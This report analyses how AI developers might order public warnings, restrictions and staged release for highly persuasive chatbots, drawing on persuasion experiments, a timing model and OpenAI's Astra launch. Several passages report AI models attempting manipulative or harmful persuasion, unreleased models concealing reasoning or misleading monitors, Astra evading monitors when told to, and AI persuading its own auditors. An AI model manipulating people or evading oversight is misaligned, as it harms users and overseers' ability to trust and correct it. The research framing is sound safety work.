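# How AI developers should order persuasive capabilities, warnings and restrictions at release

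## Persuasive AI and the steps of a release

Persuasive AI means AI systems whose output changes what people believe or do. Most of the research concerns chatbots that run on large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to produce fluent replies. An organisation can instruct such a chatbot to argue for a policy, a product or a charity in separate conversations with thousands of people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that these systems are now more persuasive than even championship debaters in text conversations. A developer with such a system has to decide when to warn the public, which uses to restrict, which safeguards to have ready and who gets access first, and each choice limits the others.

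### Persuasion, manipulation and the tendency to try

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of experiments, uses a narrower definition that requires an intentional attempt to move a person in a specified direction. This definition suits experiments, where a researcher always sets the direction, but it excludes chatbots that shift users' views without anyone intending it.

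Researchers measure persuasion by comparing people who discussed a topic with an AI to a control group that had no conversation or chatted about something neutral. The persuasive effect is the average difference in attitude or behaviour between the groups, usually given in percentage points. If people rate a new bus lane 60 out of 100 on average after discussing it with a chatbot, and a similar group that talked about cooking rates it 50, the effect is ten points.

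Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people, or by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper, contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the other person is free to weigh and reject. They count manipulation as a harm even when it fails, because the attempt itself undermines the person's ability to decide. Some cases are easy to classify, such as a fake deadline (manipulation) or an honest table of side effects (rational persuasion). A true and vivid description of a sick child in an appeal for money is harder, because it gives evidence and also plays on guilt. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.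 Measuring the persuasive effect doesn't settle the question either, since good evidence and false urgency can shift opinion by the same amount.

A system's ability to persuade also differs from its tendency to do so. Ability is how much it influences people when told to persuade them, and tendency is how often it tries to persuade or manipulate them without being told to. Akbulut and colleagues measured something close to both in nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in each conversation, such as winning support for a policy. Some instructions told it to use manipulative tactics, while others left the choice of tactics open but forbade deception. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, when the model was told to use them,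 and 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the researchers found no significant difference between these two conditions in how many participants changed their views on policy or acted on them. A developer that measures only ability or only tendency therefore can't infer the other.

Even the 8.8% figure comes from a system with a goal. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested a model without one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, freely downloadable model, on truthful arguments about harmless topics, then had it respond to simulated users who doubted some claim, without instructing it to persuade them. The extra training raised the share of first replies in which the model argued for conspiracy claims from 23% to 59%. For plainly harmful claims, the share rose from zero to 4%. The study covers one small model and counts attempts to persuade simulated users, not effects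 on real people. Still, companies do train models to sell things or act as companions, and the result suggests that a tendency to persuade can spread beyond the topics in the training data.

Models attempt persuasion far more often when instructed to. In *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), which also counts attempts, OpenAI's GPT-4o tried to persuade a simulated user of clearly harmful claims in 56% to 74% of first messages, depending on which models played the user and the judge. A developer has reason to control who can write instructions for a highly persuasive model, but a strong tendency to attempt harmful persuasion is a defect in the model itself and reaches users whatever the developer decides about access.

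### One ability, many uses

If persuasion were a separate skill, a developer could perhaps train it away and release the rest. The uses below suggest otherwise.

Few people would want a developer to block AI from persuading hesitant parents to vaccinate their children. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) randomised 1,297 parents whose children were unvaccinated against HPV or might have been. Three minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot raised parents' stated intention to vaccinate by about half a standard deviation compared with no message. Government leaflets worked just as well at first, and 45 days later they still had a modest effect, while the chatbot's had disappeared.

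Charities can use the same ability to raise money. Hackenburg and colleagues had participants chat with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or with a professional canvasser, then let them donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI about 21 pence more.

Election campaigns already use persuasive AI. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes AI agents that text voters in the US midterms, using material approved by the campaign. The agents can hold thousands of conversations a day, and some try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, uses them even though he calls himself "personally pretty against AI."

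Fraud needs much the same skills. In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends a victim by text over weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) mapped one such operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% of whom found and befriended victims. The researchers then had 22 volunteers text for a week with two partners they believed were human, one of which was an AI agent. Volunteers complied with the agent's requests 46% of the time and with the human operators' requests 18% of the time. The sample was small, and the more telling result for a developer is that three widely used content filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations. They contained nothing to flag, because asking how someone's day went and remembering the answer the next day is also what a friend or a decent health chatbot does.

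Persuasive ability is also hard to remove because an assistant is persuasive largely because it answers fully and quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive effect rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, whether a human or an AI made them. When the researchers held the AI to human message length and typing speed, its lead over coached debaters vanished. But a developer that applied these limits to its whole product would make it less useful for tutoring and research as well as for propaganda. The practical options left are to shape the tendency in training and to govern who uses the ability and for what.

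### Three routes to harm

Scammers use persuasive AI against other people, as do those who run influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert attempts to shape public opinion. The person harmed is typically not the developer's customer. They never accepted its terms and may not know that a machine wrote the messages. The developer can refuse the user's requests or ban the user, but it has no direct way to reach the target.

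**The system sways its own user.** This can happen without anyone intending it. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) follows Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Rafael Batista, a researcher NPR interviewed, worries that a chatbot may select material that pushes people further the way they already lean, leaving them more certain but no better informed. The developer's own staff are also at risk. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a system with aims of its own could use persuasion on the people who audit it, so internal testers are the first people exposed to this risk.

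**The developer decides which positions its system will argue for.** Suppose both sides of a referendum have equal access to the best model, but the model writes a stronger case for one of them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the supplier would then gain influence. They raise this as a possibility and don't report a case. Outsiders would struggle to find one because, as Batista told NPR, AI companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or choose the sources for answers. OpenAI says on its election page that it monitors its models for bias to keep ChatGPT politically neutral, but this means the company is checking its own models.

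Measures against one route can make another worse. A developer that blocks campaign messages on one issue to prevent misuse also decides which arguments its system will supply, which is the power that the third route concerns. Restrictions on persuasion have this drawback even when the motive is good.

### From training to published weights

In a public warning, a developer states before or at release that a system can strongly influence people and explains how someone might misuse it. A restriction limits who may use the system, for what purposes, how fast or through which product. A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that makes harmful use less likely or less effective, such as training the model to refuse certain requests. Developers can introduce all three at several points in a release, but some of those opportunities are permanently lost once they pass.

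For these purposes, a release starts with training, when the developer shapes the model's habits as well as its skills. Chang and colleagues' result is relevant at this step because training on a batch of harmless sales dialogues may be enough to change how the model treats a conspiracy theory. The developer then tests the model internally with staff or paid participants. Some companies compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which their own rules require more safeguards or review.

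External testers, who may be academics, specialist firms or government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, then test the model. Outside evidence on persuasion has often arrived late. Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them at that institute, ran their experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, and the models they tested included ChatGPT-4o, which the public had been using since 2024.

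Developers usually publish a system card (Google calls it a model card) when they release a model. It reports the test results and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Google included manipulation results for Gemini 3 Pro in the model's card in 2025, but the rates at which the model used manipulative tactics did not appear until March 2026, in a paper by Akbulut and colleagues, months after customers got the model.

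In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps, with time between them to look for problems. The developer may begin with selected customers and then move to general release, when any customer can use the system. It may also open an API, which lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive replies. The API sometimes opens on the same day as the chatbot, but it should be a separate step because a campaign's texting agent or a shop's sales assistant can run on it, and people who chat with those products don't see the developer's own app or any notice inside it.

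Some developers go on to publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. Anyone can then copy the model and run it privately. Nobody can recall the copies, and the people who have them can retrain them. Chang and colleagues did all their retraining on a single graphics processor, in runs of at most four hours.

| Step | Where a warning can enter | Where a restriction can enter | Where a safeguard can enter |
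|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Early notice to governments or other developers, with no measurements yet | Staff access only | Choice of training examples; refusal training |
| Internal tests | First warning with numbers behind it | Staff and paid participants only | Retraining while no customer depends on the system |
| External testers | Testers' own findings, if their contract lets them publish | Named testers under agreement | Outside attempts to get past the refusals |
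| System card | Public account of results and residual risk | Published list of banned uses | Description of the measures, open to criticism |
| Limited access | Notice to the first customers | Selected customers; caps on volume | Monitoring of real use on a small scale |
| General release | Notice on screen before a chat begins | Usage rules; account bans | Monitoring at full scale |
| API | Contract terms that oblige companies to inform the people their software talks to | Vetting of companies by intended use | Filters on traffic, with little view of who receives it |
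| Published weights | Only useful before publication | Licence terms, hard to enforce | Whatever training left in the model, until someone trains it out |

### Why order matters more than for a software flaw

Software companies have a settled routine for handling security flaws. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, the maker releases a patch, and the details become public around the same time. If the details come out before the patch, the patch still fixes the flaw on every machine that installs it.

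A developer can change a persuasive model too, but the change will only affect later conversations and won't help people who have already talked to the model. Those people may not even notice that anything happened. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Fixing one company's model also doesn't protect anyone from a rival's.

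The contrast is softened by the fact that persuasion wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues retested their participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a sense, an audience recovers without a patch. But people can vote or transfer money before the effect fades, and scam victims don't get their savings back once they stop feeling affection for the scammer.

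Experiments suggest that a short notice can give people some resistance to AI persuasion within minutes. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that people can prompt chatbots to persuade, and so to give biased or selective information, in two studies with 3,208 people. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure of a chatbot's persuasive intent, on policy issues where AI had already been shown to shift opinion, and found that disclosure reduced persuasion. But researchers showed participants these notices, and a scammer will not. Outside the laboratory, people have to hear the warning, believe it, and remember it when a friendly stranger texts. Building that resistance across a whole public seems very likely to take months or longer, though neither experiment was designed to measure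 this.

The public can prepare during the lead time, which is the period between a warning and when the capability becomes widely available from this developer or another. A developer that warns only after general release will reach many people after their first persuasive conversation with the model. If it waits until the weights are public, it can no longer combine the warning with restrictions it can enforce.

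## The possible orders of warning, restriction and release

A developer with a highly persuasive system can order the warning, restrictions and release in six main ways. Each gives some people time to prepare and puts the burden on others.

| Order | What it assumes | Who gains time | Who bears the cost | What makes it fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release, then react to incidents | Harm is visible and reversible | The developer and its customers | People persuaded before anyone reacts | Nobody notices the incidents |
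| Warn and release on the same day | People can protect themselves as fast as others can misuse the system | The developer, which surprises its rivals | People who hear the warning late or never | Coverage of the launch crowds out the warning |
| Warn, release under restrictions, then widen access | Restrictions hold and somebody uses the time | The public, banks, platforms and governments | Customers who wait or meet refusals; the developer, in lost sales | A leak or a rival's system ends the wait |
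| Restrict quietly, warn later | Safeguards work without the public's help | The developer's safety staff | The public, which can't prepare; users who get no explanation | Someone gets round the restrictions or exposes them |
| Demonstrate without releasing | Outsiders believe the demonstration | The public and governments, but also rivals | The developer, which earns nothing; would-be users | The developer shows only selected results, or rivals copy them |
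| Withhold both system and news | Secrecy holds and internal use is safe | The developer alone | The public; staff who work with the system | Staff talk, or a rival releases an equivalent |

### Orders that give the public little notice

Releasing first suits products whose faults show quickly, but the effects of persuasion are often slow to appear. Hackenburg and colleagues found that listeners barely noticed when a persuader's claims were inaccurate, so few would think to complain. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that AI's role in a harm is often indirect and unpredictable, far more so than smoking's role in disease. Even with smoking, societies took decades to act after the danger became common knowledge.

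The best argument for releasing first is that the harm may be small. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI out-persuades expert humans in studies but sees no evidence that it does so in the real world, even though any campaign or intelligence agency can get the technology. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks real-world influence may be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest. If they are right, a developer that releases first and waits for incidents would do little harm. But a successful covert operation would also leave few traces, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence either way.

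A warning published on the day of release takes the developer almost no effort, and it can help a customer who reads it before the first conversation. It helps the target of a scam much less, because the target isn't a customer and will hear of the danger later from a bank or a newspaper, if at all.

The case for quiet restrictions is stronger, because scammers learn from a public warning that a system is worth trying, whereas a silent safeguard gives the developer time to test its defences before many people attack them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one way to do this, making a model refuse more requests from accounts the company considers high-risk, although OpenAI announced that policy openly. Silence is particularly risky with persuasion. A user who finds that a chatbot won't write a leaflet for one side of a referendum, and gets no explanation, may reasonably suspect the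 company of taking sides. That user then has a reason to distrust the company's later warning.

### Orders that hold the system back

A developer that demonstrates a system without releasing it has to convince people who can't test it themselves. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), a review of releases between 2018 and 2022, notes that companies with closed systems could pick flattering examples, such as images that showed only animals or human silhouettes. Outsiders can learn little about a system's biases from such examples.

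Persuasion is even harder to demonstrate honestly than hacking. A recording of a hack is enough to show that it worked, but a recording of someone changing their mind shows very little without a control group. A developer that chooses this order therefore has to publish an experiment, preferably one that outsiders ran. Its rivals will also learn from the experiment what is possible.

Complete secrecy keeps that hint from rivals, but it also means that only the developer can use the system, including on the officials who regulate it. Secrecy is also hard to keep. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises an Axios investigation in which more than two dozen sources described unreleased models, some of which had concealed their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them. Employees disagreed about whether to release such models or keep them for internal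 use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. The public got this warning from anonymous staff, without the measurements a planned warning could have included. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." That is true of a persuasive model, since the developer's own staff talk to it every day.

### Staged release and its limits

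The order that warns first and then widens access depends on staged release. Solaiman places staged release on a scale with six levels of access:

1. Fully closed: only the developer can use the system.
2. Staged: the developer opens the system gradually.
3. Hosted: people use the model through a website or app on the developer's servers.
4. API: other companies' software can send requests to the model.
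5. Downloadable: people can copy the model itself.
6. Fully open: the training data and all other components are public too.

The more open a system is, the more easily outsiders can audit it and the less its developer can control its use. Staged release differs from the other levels on the scale because it describes movement over time, and a developer can stop at any of the later levels. OpenAI's nine-month release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known early example. Solaiman found no standard length for a stage, but estimated that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

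A release stage can end before the developer intends. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Approved users can also share passwords, screens or files with people the developer never approved.

Stein-Perlman, in *Staged release*, observes that "staged release" has lost its precise meaning now that companies mostly sell access to models and keep the weights. It may now mean starting with a weaker version, few users or limited features. For persuasive capabilities, limiting features looks most useful. A developer could open its chat app but hold back the API, so that software that texts thousands of strangers couldn't use the model.

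Stein-Perlman doubts that staged release does much good when each model is only slightly better than the last, because the public already has access to almost the same capability. The exceptions are a small advance that makes catastrophic misuse possible and a company that tests its models badly or can't prevent misuse. A commenter on the post agreed about small steps but defended staged release because it stops companies from publishing the weights of powerful models immediately.

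Small increases in persuasive ability can add up. Suppose each new model shifts attitudes by one percentage point more than the last. No single release would seem to justify a warning, but after ten releases the public would face a model that shifts attitudes by ten points more than the one they knew. A developer can avoid this by basing its warnings on a model's total persuasive ability instead of the increase since the last release.

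### What people can do with the time

Lead time is useful only if somebody prepares. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Toner calls the gap between the first system with a dangerous capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argues that the best model at any moment is extremely expensive to train, but the cost of matching a given level of ability then falls quickly. Trying to prevent that ability from ever spreading would require increasingly intrusive controls on more and more people, and would still fail. She concludes that society should use the delay to build defences.

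Toner writes that developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while, which delays its end. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting a capability before it arrives, so that the buffer starts earlier. She acknowledges that it may still be too short if AI advances very fast, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes already available models more dangerous. Persuasion seems exposed to the second risk, because Chang and colleagues changed a small model's tendency to persuade with a few hours of training on one processor.

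Bernardi and colleagues sort society's defences by whether they make harmful use harder or less worthwhile (avoidance), make it less likely to succeed (defence), or limit the damage afterwards (remedy). Their examples against election manipulation are criminal penalties and checks that social media accounts belong to humans for avoidance, public awareness campaigns and tools that detect AI content for defence, and independent investigations or, in extreme cases, a new vote for remedy. They don't claim to have tested these measures. A developer's public warning mainly helps the awareness campaigns. A few months' notice is far too short to pass new criminal laws.

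Fraud is a more hopeful example. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* discusses how to prepare for a system that could largely automate convincing scam emails aimed at particular people. Bernardi and colleagues suggest training staff, flagging suspicious messages, and requiring a colleague's approval before an employee can open sensitive files. A bank could apply the same rule to large transfers. A scammer would then have to fool two people, one of whom he has built no rapport with. Approval rules don't require anyone to become better at resisting persuasion, and a few hundred institutions can adopt them faster than a whole population can change its habits.

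### A timing model

A simple model illustrates how the length of the notice matters. The model does not come from a study, and its numbers are assumptions.

Let L be the useful lead time in months. It runs from the warning to general release or to the arrival of a rival's equivalent system, whichever comes first. Let P be the share of the harm from persuasion that people's preparation prevents. Then:

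P(L) = Pmax(1 − e^(−L/τ))

Pmax is the most protection that preparation could give, and τ (tau) is the number of months people take to gain about 63% of it. With Pmax = 0.3 and τ = 3 months, a three-month lead gives a P of about 0.19, meaning preparation prevents about 19% of the harm. If a rival arrives after one month, P is only about 0.085.

| Useful lead time | Pmax = 0.3, τ = 3 months | Pmax = 0.3, τ = 12 months | Pmax = 0.05, τ = 3 months |
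|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.085 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| 3 months | 0.19 | 0.066 | 0.032 |
| 4 months | 0.22 | 0.085 | 0.037 |
| 8 months | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.047 |

The early months matter most when people learn quickly. With τ at three months, the first month adds 8.5 percentage points of protection and the fourth adds only three. If preparation depends on new laws or school lessons, τ is more likely to be a year or longer, so a few months' notice achieves little. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) draws a related distinction between a society's short-term capacity to absorb a shock and its longer-term capacity to plan for future ones, and a single τ can't describe both.

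The formula also leaves out what people learn after release. A same-day warning gives L = 0 and therefore no protection at the start, but people can still learn from it over the following months. An earlier warning prevents the harm in the meantime, which matters most if an election falls in that period.

### When a rival arrives

A developer does not control when its rivals release their models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures models' general ability with an aggregate score called the Capabilities Index. Since January 2026, the best models whose weights anyone can download have trailed the best closed models on this index by an average of four months.

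Suppose a developer warns the public on the day it finishes a model, then holds the model back. If a downloadable equivalent appears four months later, further waiting adds no useful lead time, and protection stops rising at about 0.22. The calculation is rough because Epoch AI measures the gap between release dates. Rivals that would have trained on the model's answers might take longer to catch up if the developer never released it.

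The four-month figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate from October 2025 was about three months. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, which would make it nearly eight months. For hacking ability, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI cautions that this result can't be applied to other capabilities, so a developer planning around persuasion would need to compare open and closed models on persuasion itself.

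Rivals can release comparable closed models much sooner. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day in February 2026 with scores 0.6 points apart. If a competitor that close releases an equally persuasive model without warning anyone, the useful lead time shrinks to weeks or days. A closed competitor can at least adopt the same restrictions, but nobody can impose them on someone running downloaded weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year.

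### Costs, and a public that warnings can't protect

Protection has to outweigh three drawbacks. If the developer delays release, people wait longer for useful services, such as a chatbot that answers parents' questions about vaccines. The warning may attract people who want to misuse the system. It may also make the public distrust true messages. Bernardi and colleagues describe one form of this distrust, the "liar's dividend", in which a politician can dismiss genuine evidence as fake because people believe they can't tell AI content from real content.

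These costs can go into the same illustrative model. Let H be the harm if nobody prepares, b the benefit lost per month of delay, D the months of delay, and F the combined cost of extra misuse and lost trust. The net value of warning early is then:

N = H × P(L) − bD − F

In this example, H = 100, b = 4 and F = 5, while Pmax and τ return to 0.3 and three months. A developer that warns and then delays release by three months prevents 19 units of harm but loses 17 through the warning and delay, for a net gain of 2. If a rival arrives after one month and the developer releases at once, it has a net loss of 0.5. If the developer had already planned three more months of testing and warns at the start of them, the warning adds no delay and the net gain is 14. Warning earlier loses much less than releasing later in this example, and it loses less for any positive b.

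The conclusions change when Pmax is near zero. At a Pmax of 0.05, three months' notice prevents about 3 units of harm, less than the 5 that the warning causes, so even an early warning with no delay does more harm than good. A rival's arrival date then hardly affects the value of warning. Restrictions are still useful because they reduce misuse without requiring the public to act, but only until harmful users can switch to another system. When Pmax is this low, a developer would do better to restrict first and keep its public notice short.

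Pmax can be low for the public but higher for some institutions. The bank with a second-approval rule may prevent far more than 5% of its losses even if its customers are as easy to persuade as before. A developer could therefore have good reason to brief banks and messaging platforms early, even if it doubts that a general announcement would help. In experiments, notices shown just before a conversation have reduced persuasion, which is evidence against a Pmax of zero, at least for people who see the notice.

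### GPT-6 Astra, a warning before release

OpenAI warned first in August 2026, though about hacking, not persuasion. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its own safety rules. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before, and said it wanted to be transparent with the public and security specialists. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and promised tests with government agencies and safety organisations.

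Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced a new cybersecurity model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and wider access for approved defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue provided GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, without its system-level cyber safeguards, and Daybreak Red provided GPT-5.6-Cyber for more advanced work.

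On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. When OpenAI tested whether the model could be tricked into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions at first, with Daybreak Blue to follow.

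The release began on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to get it "in the coming days." OpenAI had warned about hacking before the release, but its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed only on release day that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

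The first release came 27 days after the first warning. In the timing model, giving the general public that much notice would have a value of about 0.08. The strictest limits on Astra's cyber functions lasted longer than 27 days.

With persuasion, too, a developer can issue a warning while its results are still preliminary, then confirm or withdraw it, and use the interval to strengthen safeguards. It should expect complaints from legitimate users, since OpenAI predicted that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers later complained to TechCrunch that limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable models with the safeguards removed. A health charity could make the same complaint about limits on persuasion.

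The public may also see a contradiction when a developer warns about a model and then releases it. TechRadar's headline about the launch, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, continued "releases it anyway" (Fadilpašić, 2026). One headline doesn't show that OpenAI lost credibility, but a developer that warns and then releases should explain what changed in between.

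Developers also do not fully control the order. Before Astra, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to around 20 organisations at the US government's request, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and the government had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for all customers. The government could intervene similarly in a developer's plan for a persuasive system.

Other parts of the sequence would be hard to copy. OpenAI could sell Astra while refusing most advanced hacking requests because they are fairly distinct from its other work. Persuasion can't be separated from an assistant's other work, so a developer would have to restrict customers, volume or particular uses instead. A warning would also be harder to justify. A working attack on a browser proves that a model can attack browsers. But Linch (2026) judges in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that people understand AI's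 persuasive abilities substantially less well than its cyber abilities.

The largest difference between cyber and persuasive capabilities is what defenders can do with early access. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that Poland's computer emergency team used the company's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik, a maker of network equipment. MikroTik released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had seen. Fraud investigators with early access to a persuasive model could study its tactics and redesign their checks on payments, but they could not make their customers less vulnerable to those tactics by releasing a software update.

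## Measuring persuasion before release

To test how persuasive a model is, developers need people to talk to it and report their views before and after, whereas they can test its hacking ability on computers as often as they like. The persuasion test also has to finish early enough to influence the release, which limits how much developers can learn from it.

### The randomised design

The most reliable studies of AI persuasion use a randomised controlled trial, the design that medical researchers use to test drugs. It has five steps:

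1. Each participant rates their agreement with a statement, such as a proposed policy, from 0 to 100. This is the baseline attitude.
2. A computer assigns participants to groups at random. One group will talk to the AI, another may talk to a human persuader, and a control group will hear no persuasion.
3. The participants have their conversations.
4. They rate the same statement again.
5. The researchers subtract the control group's average final rating from the AI group's. This difference in means is the persuasive effect.

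Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversations begin. If participants could choose their group, the people who picked the AI might be more willing to change their minds. The control group shows how far ratings would have moved anyway, for instance because people think harder about a question the second time they answer it.

Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. This active control cancels out any effect of simply having a pleasant chat with a machine. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave their control group cards with one-sided arguments, so their results show what a conversation adds beyond reading such arguments. The same model would usually look less persuasive against the cards than against a neutral chat, so comparing two companies' results requires checking what their control groups did.

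Some researchers ask people how persuasive a message seems instead of measuring whether it changes their views. Noels and colleagues treat this distinction as critical. A reader can admire an argument and still disagree with it, so developers should base release decisions on measured change.

### How many people a test needs

People's ratings vary widely, and a small trial can easily mistake this variation for an effect or miss a real one. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

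n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

δ (delta) is the smallest difference the trial should detect, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread within a group. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

Most of the spread in final ratings comes from what people thought beforehand, and researchers can use the baseline ratings to adjust for it. If final ratings have a spread of 30 points and a correlation of 0.75 with the baseline, the adjustment reduces the spread to about 20 and cuts the number of people needed by more than half.

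The table uses a σ of 20 points. It estimates recruitment time from the pace of the experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). These included 76,977 people in just over five months, an average of about 480 a day, counting the gaps between experiments.

| Difference to detect | People per group | Days to recruit two groups |
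|---|---|---|
| 13 points | about 40 | less than 1 |
| 4 points | about 390 | 2 |
| 2.5 points | about 1,000 | 4 |
| 1 point | about 6,300 | 26 |

A developer can therefore find out within days whether a model persuades people at all, because the effect is likely to be large. Finding out whether it is one point more persuasive than its predecessor takes nearly four weeks, about the time between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the release. Money is a smaller obstacle than time, since the one-point trial costs about £63,000 in participant fees if each person spends 25 minutes at the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid.

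A developer in a hurry may run the smaller trial anyway. With 390 people per group, it would detect a true one-point rise only about 11% of the time. Otherwise the developer would report "no significant difference", which a committee could easily read as "no increase". Small increases could then add up unnoticed, unless the developer measures every model's total effect against the same neutral chat, with the same statements, and publishes the margin of error each time.

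Adding human persuaders takes even longer. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their debaters three weeks' notice. The 56 debaters produced 1,030 conversations, about a sixth of the number needed for a one-point comparison. Most developers would have to compare their model with published human results instead.

### AI against expert humans

Hackenburg and colleagues gave human persuaders an unusually good chance to succeed. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, who were either targets of persuasion or controls. Three experiments measured attitudes to ten British policy proposals, and the fourth measured donations. Participants exchanged typed messages for two to ten turns without being told whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to argue from facts and evidence.

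| Human persuaders | Number | Selection and preparation | Effect against a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Online workers without preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Best performers among 1,154 entrants in a four-round tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Typically about 10,000 career conversations; a week to prepare | 6.9 | 5.9 |
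| Elite debaters | 56 | Semi-finalists or better at major international contests; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | Returning debaters after two four-hour coaching sessions | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All groups except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the ten proposals themselves. Averages could hide a few gifted people who beat the AI, so the researchers estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two experiments. The best was a coached debater at 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average. The estimation method pulls extreme results towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, only three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's average, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance. The AI also persuaded 48% of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, compared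 with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

The coached debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see which of their own conversations had changed minds, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. After coaching, they wrote messages 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (margin of error −0.5 to 2.5). Compared only with AI conversations from the same experiment, they narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1. Coaching may well help a little, but a trial with about 1,000 conversations per group can't reliably detect a one-point gain.

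The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the AI was held to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (margin of error −1.7 to 1.6). A developer therefore needs to test a model at the speed and message length that customers will get.

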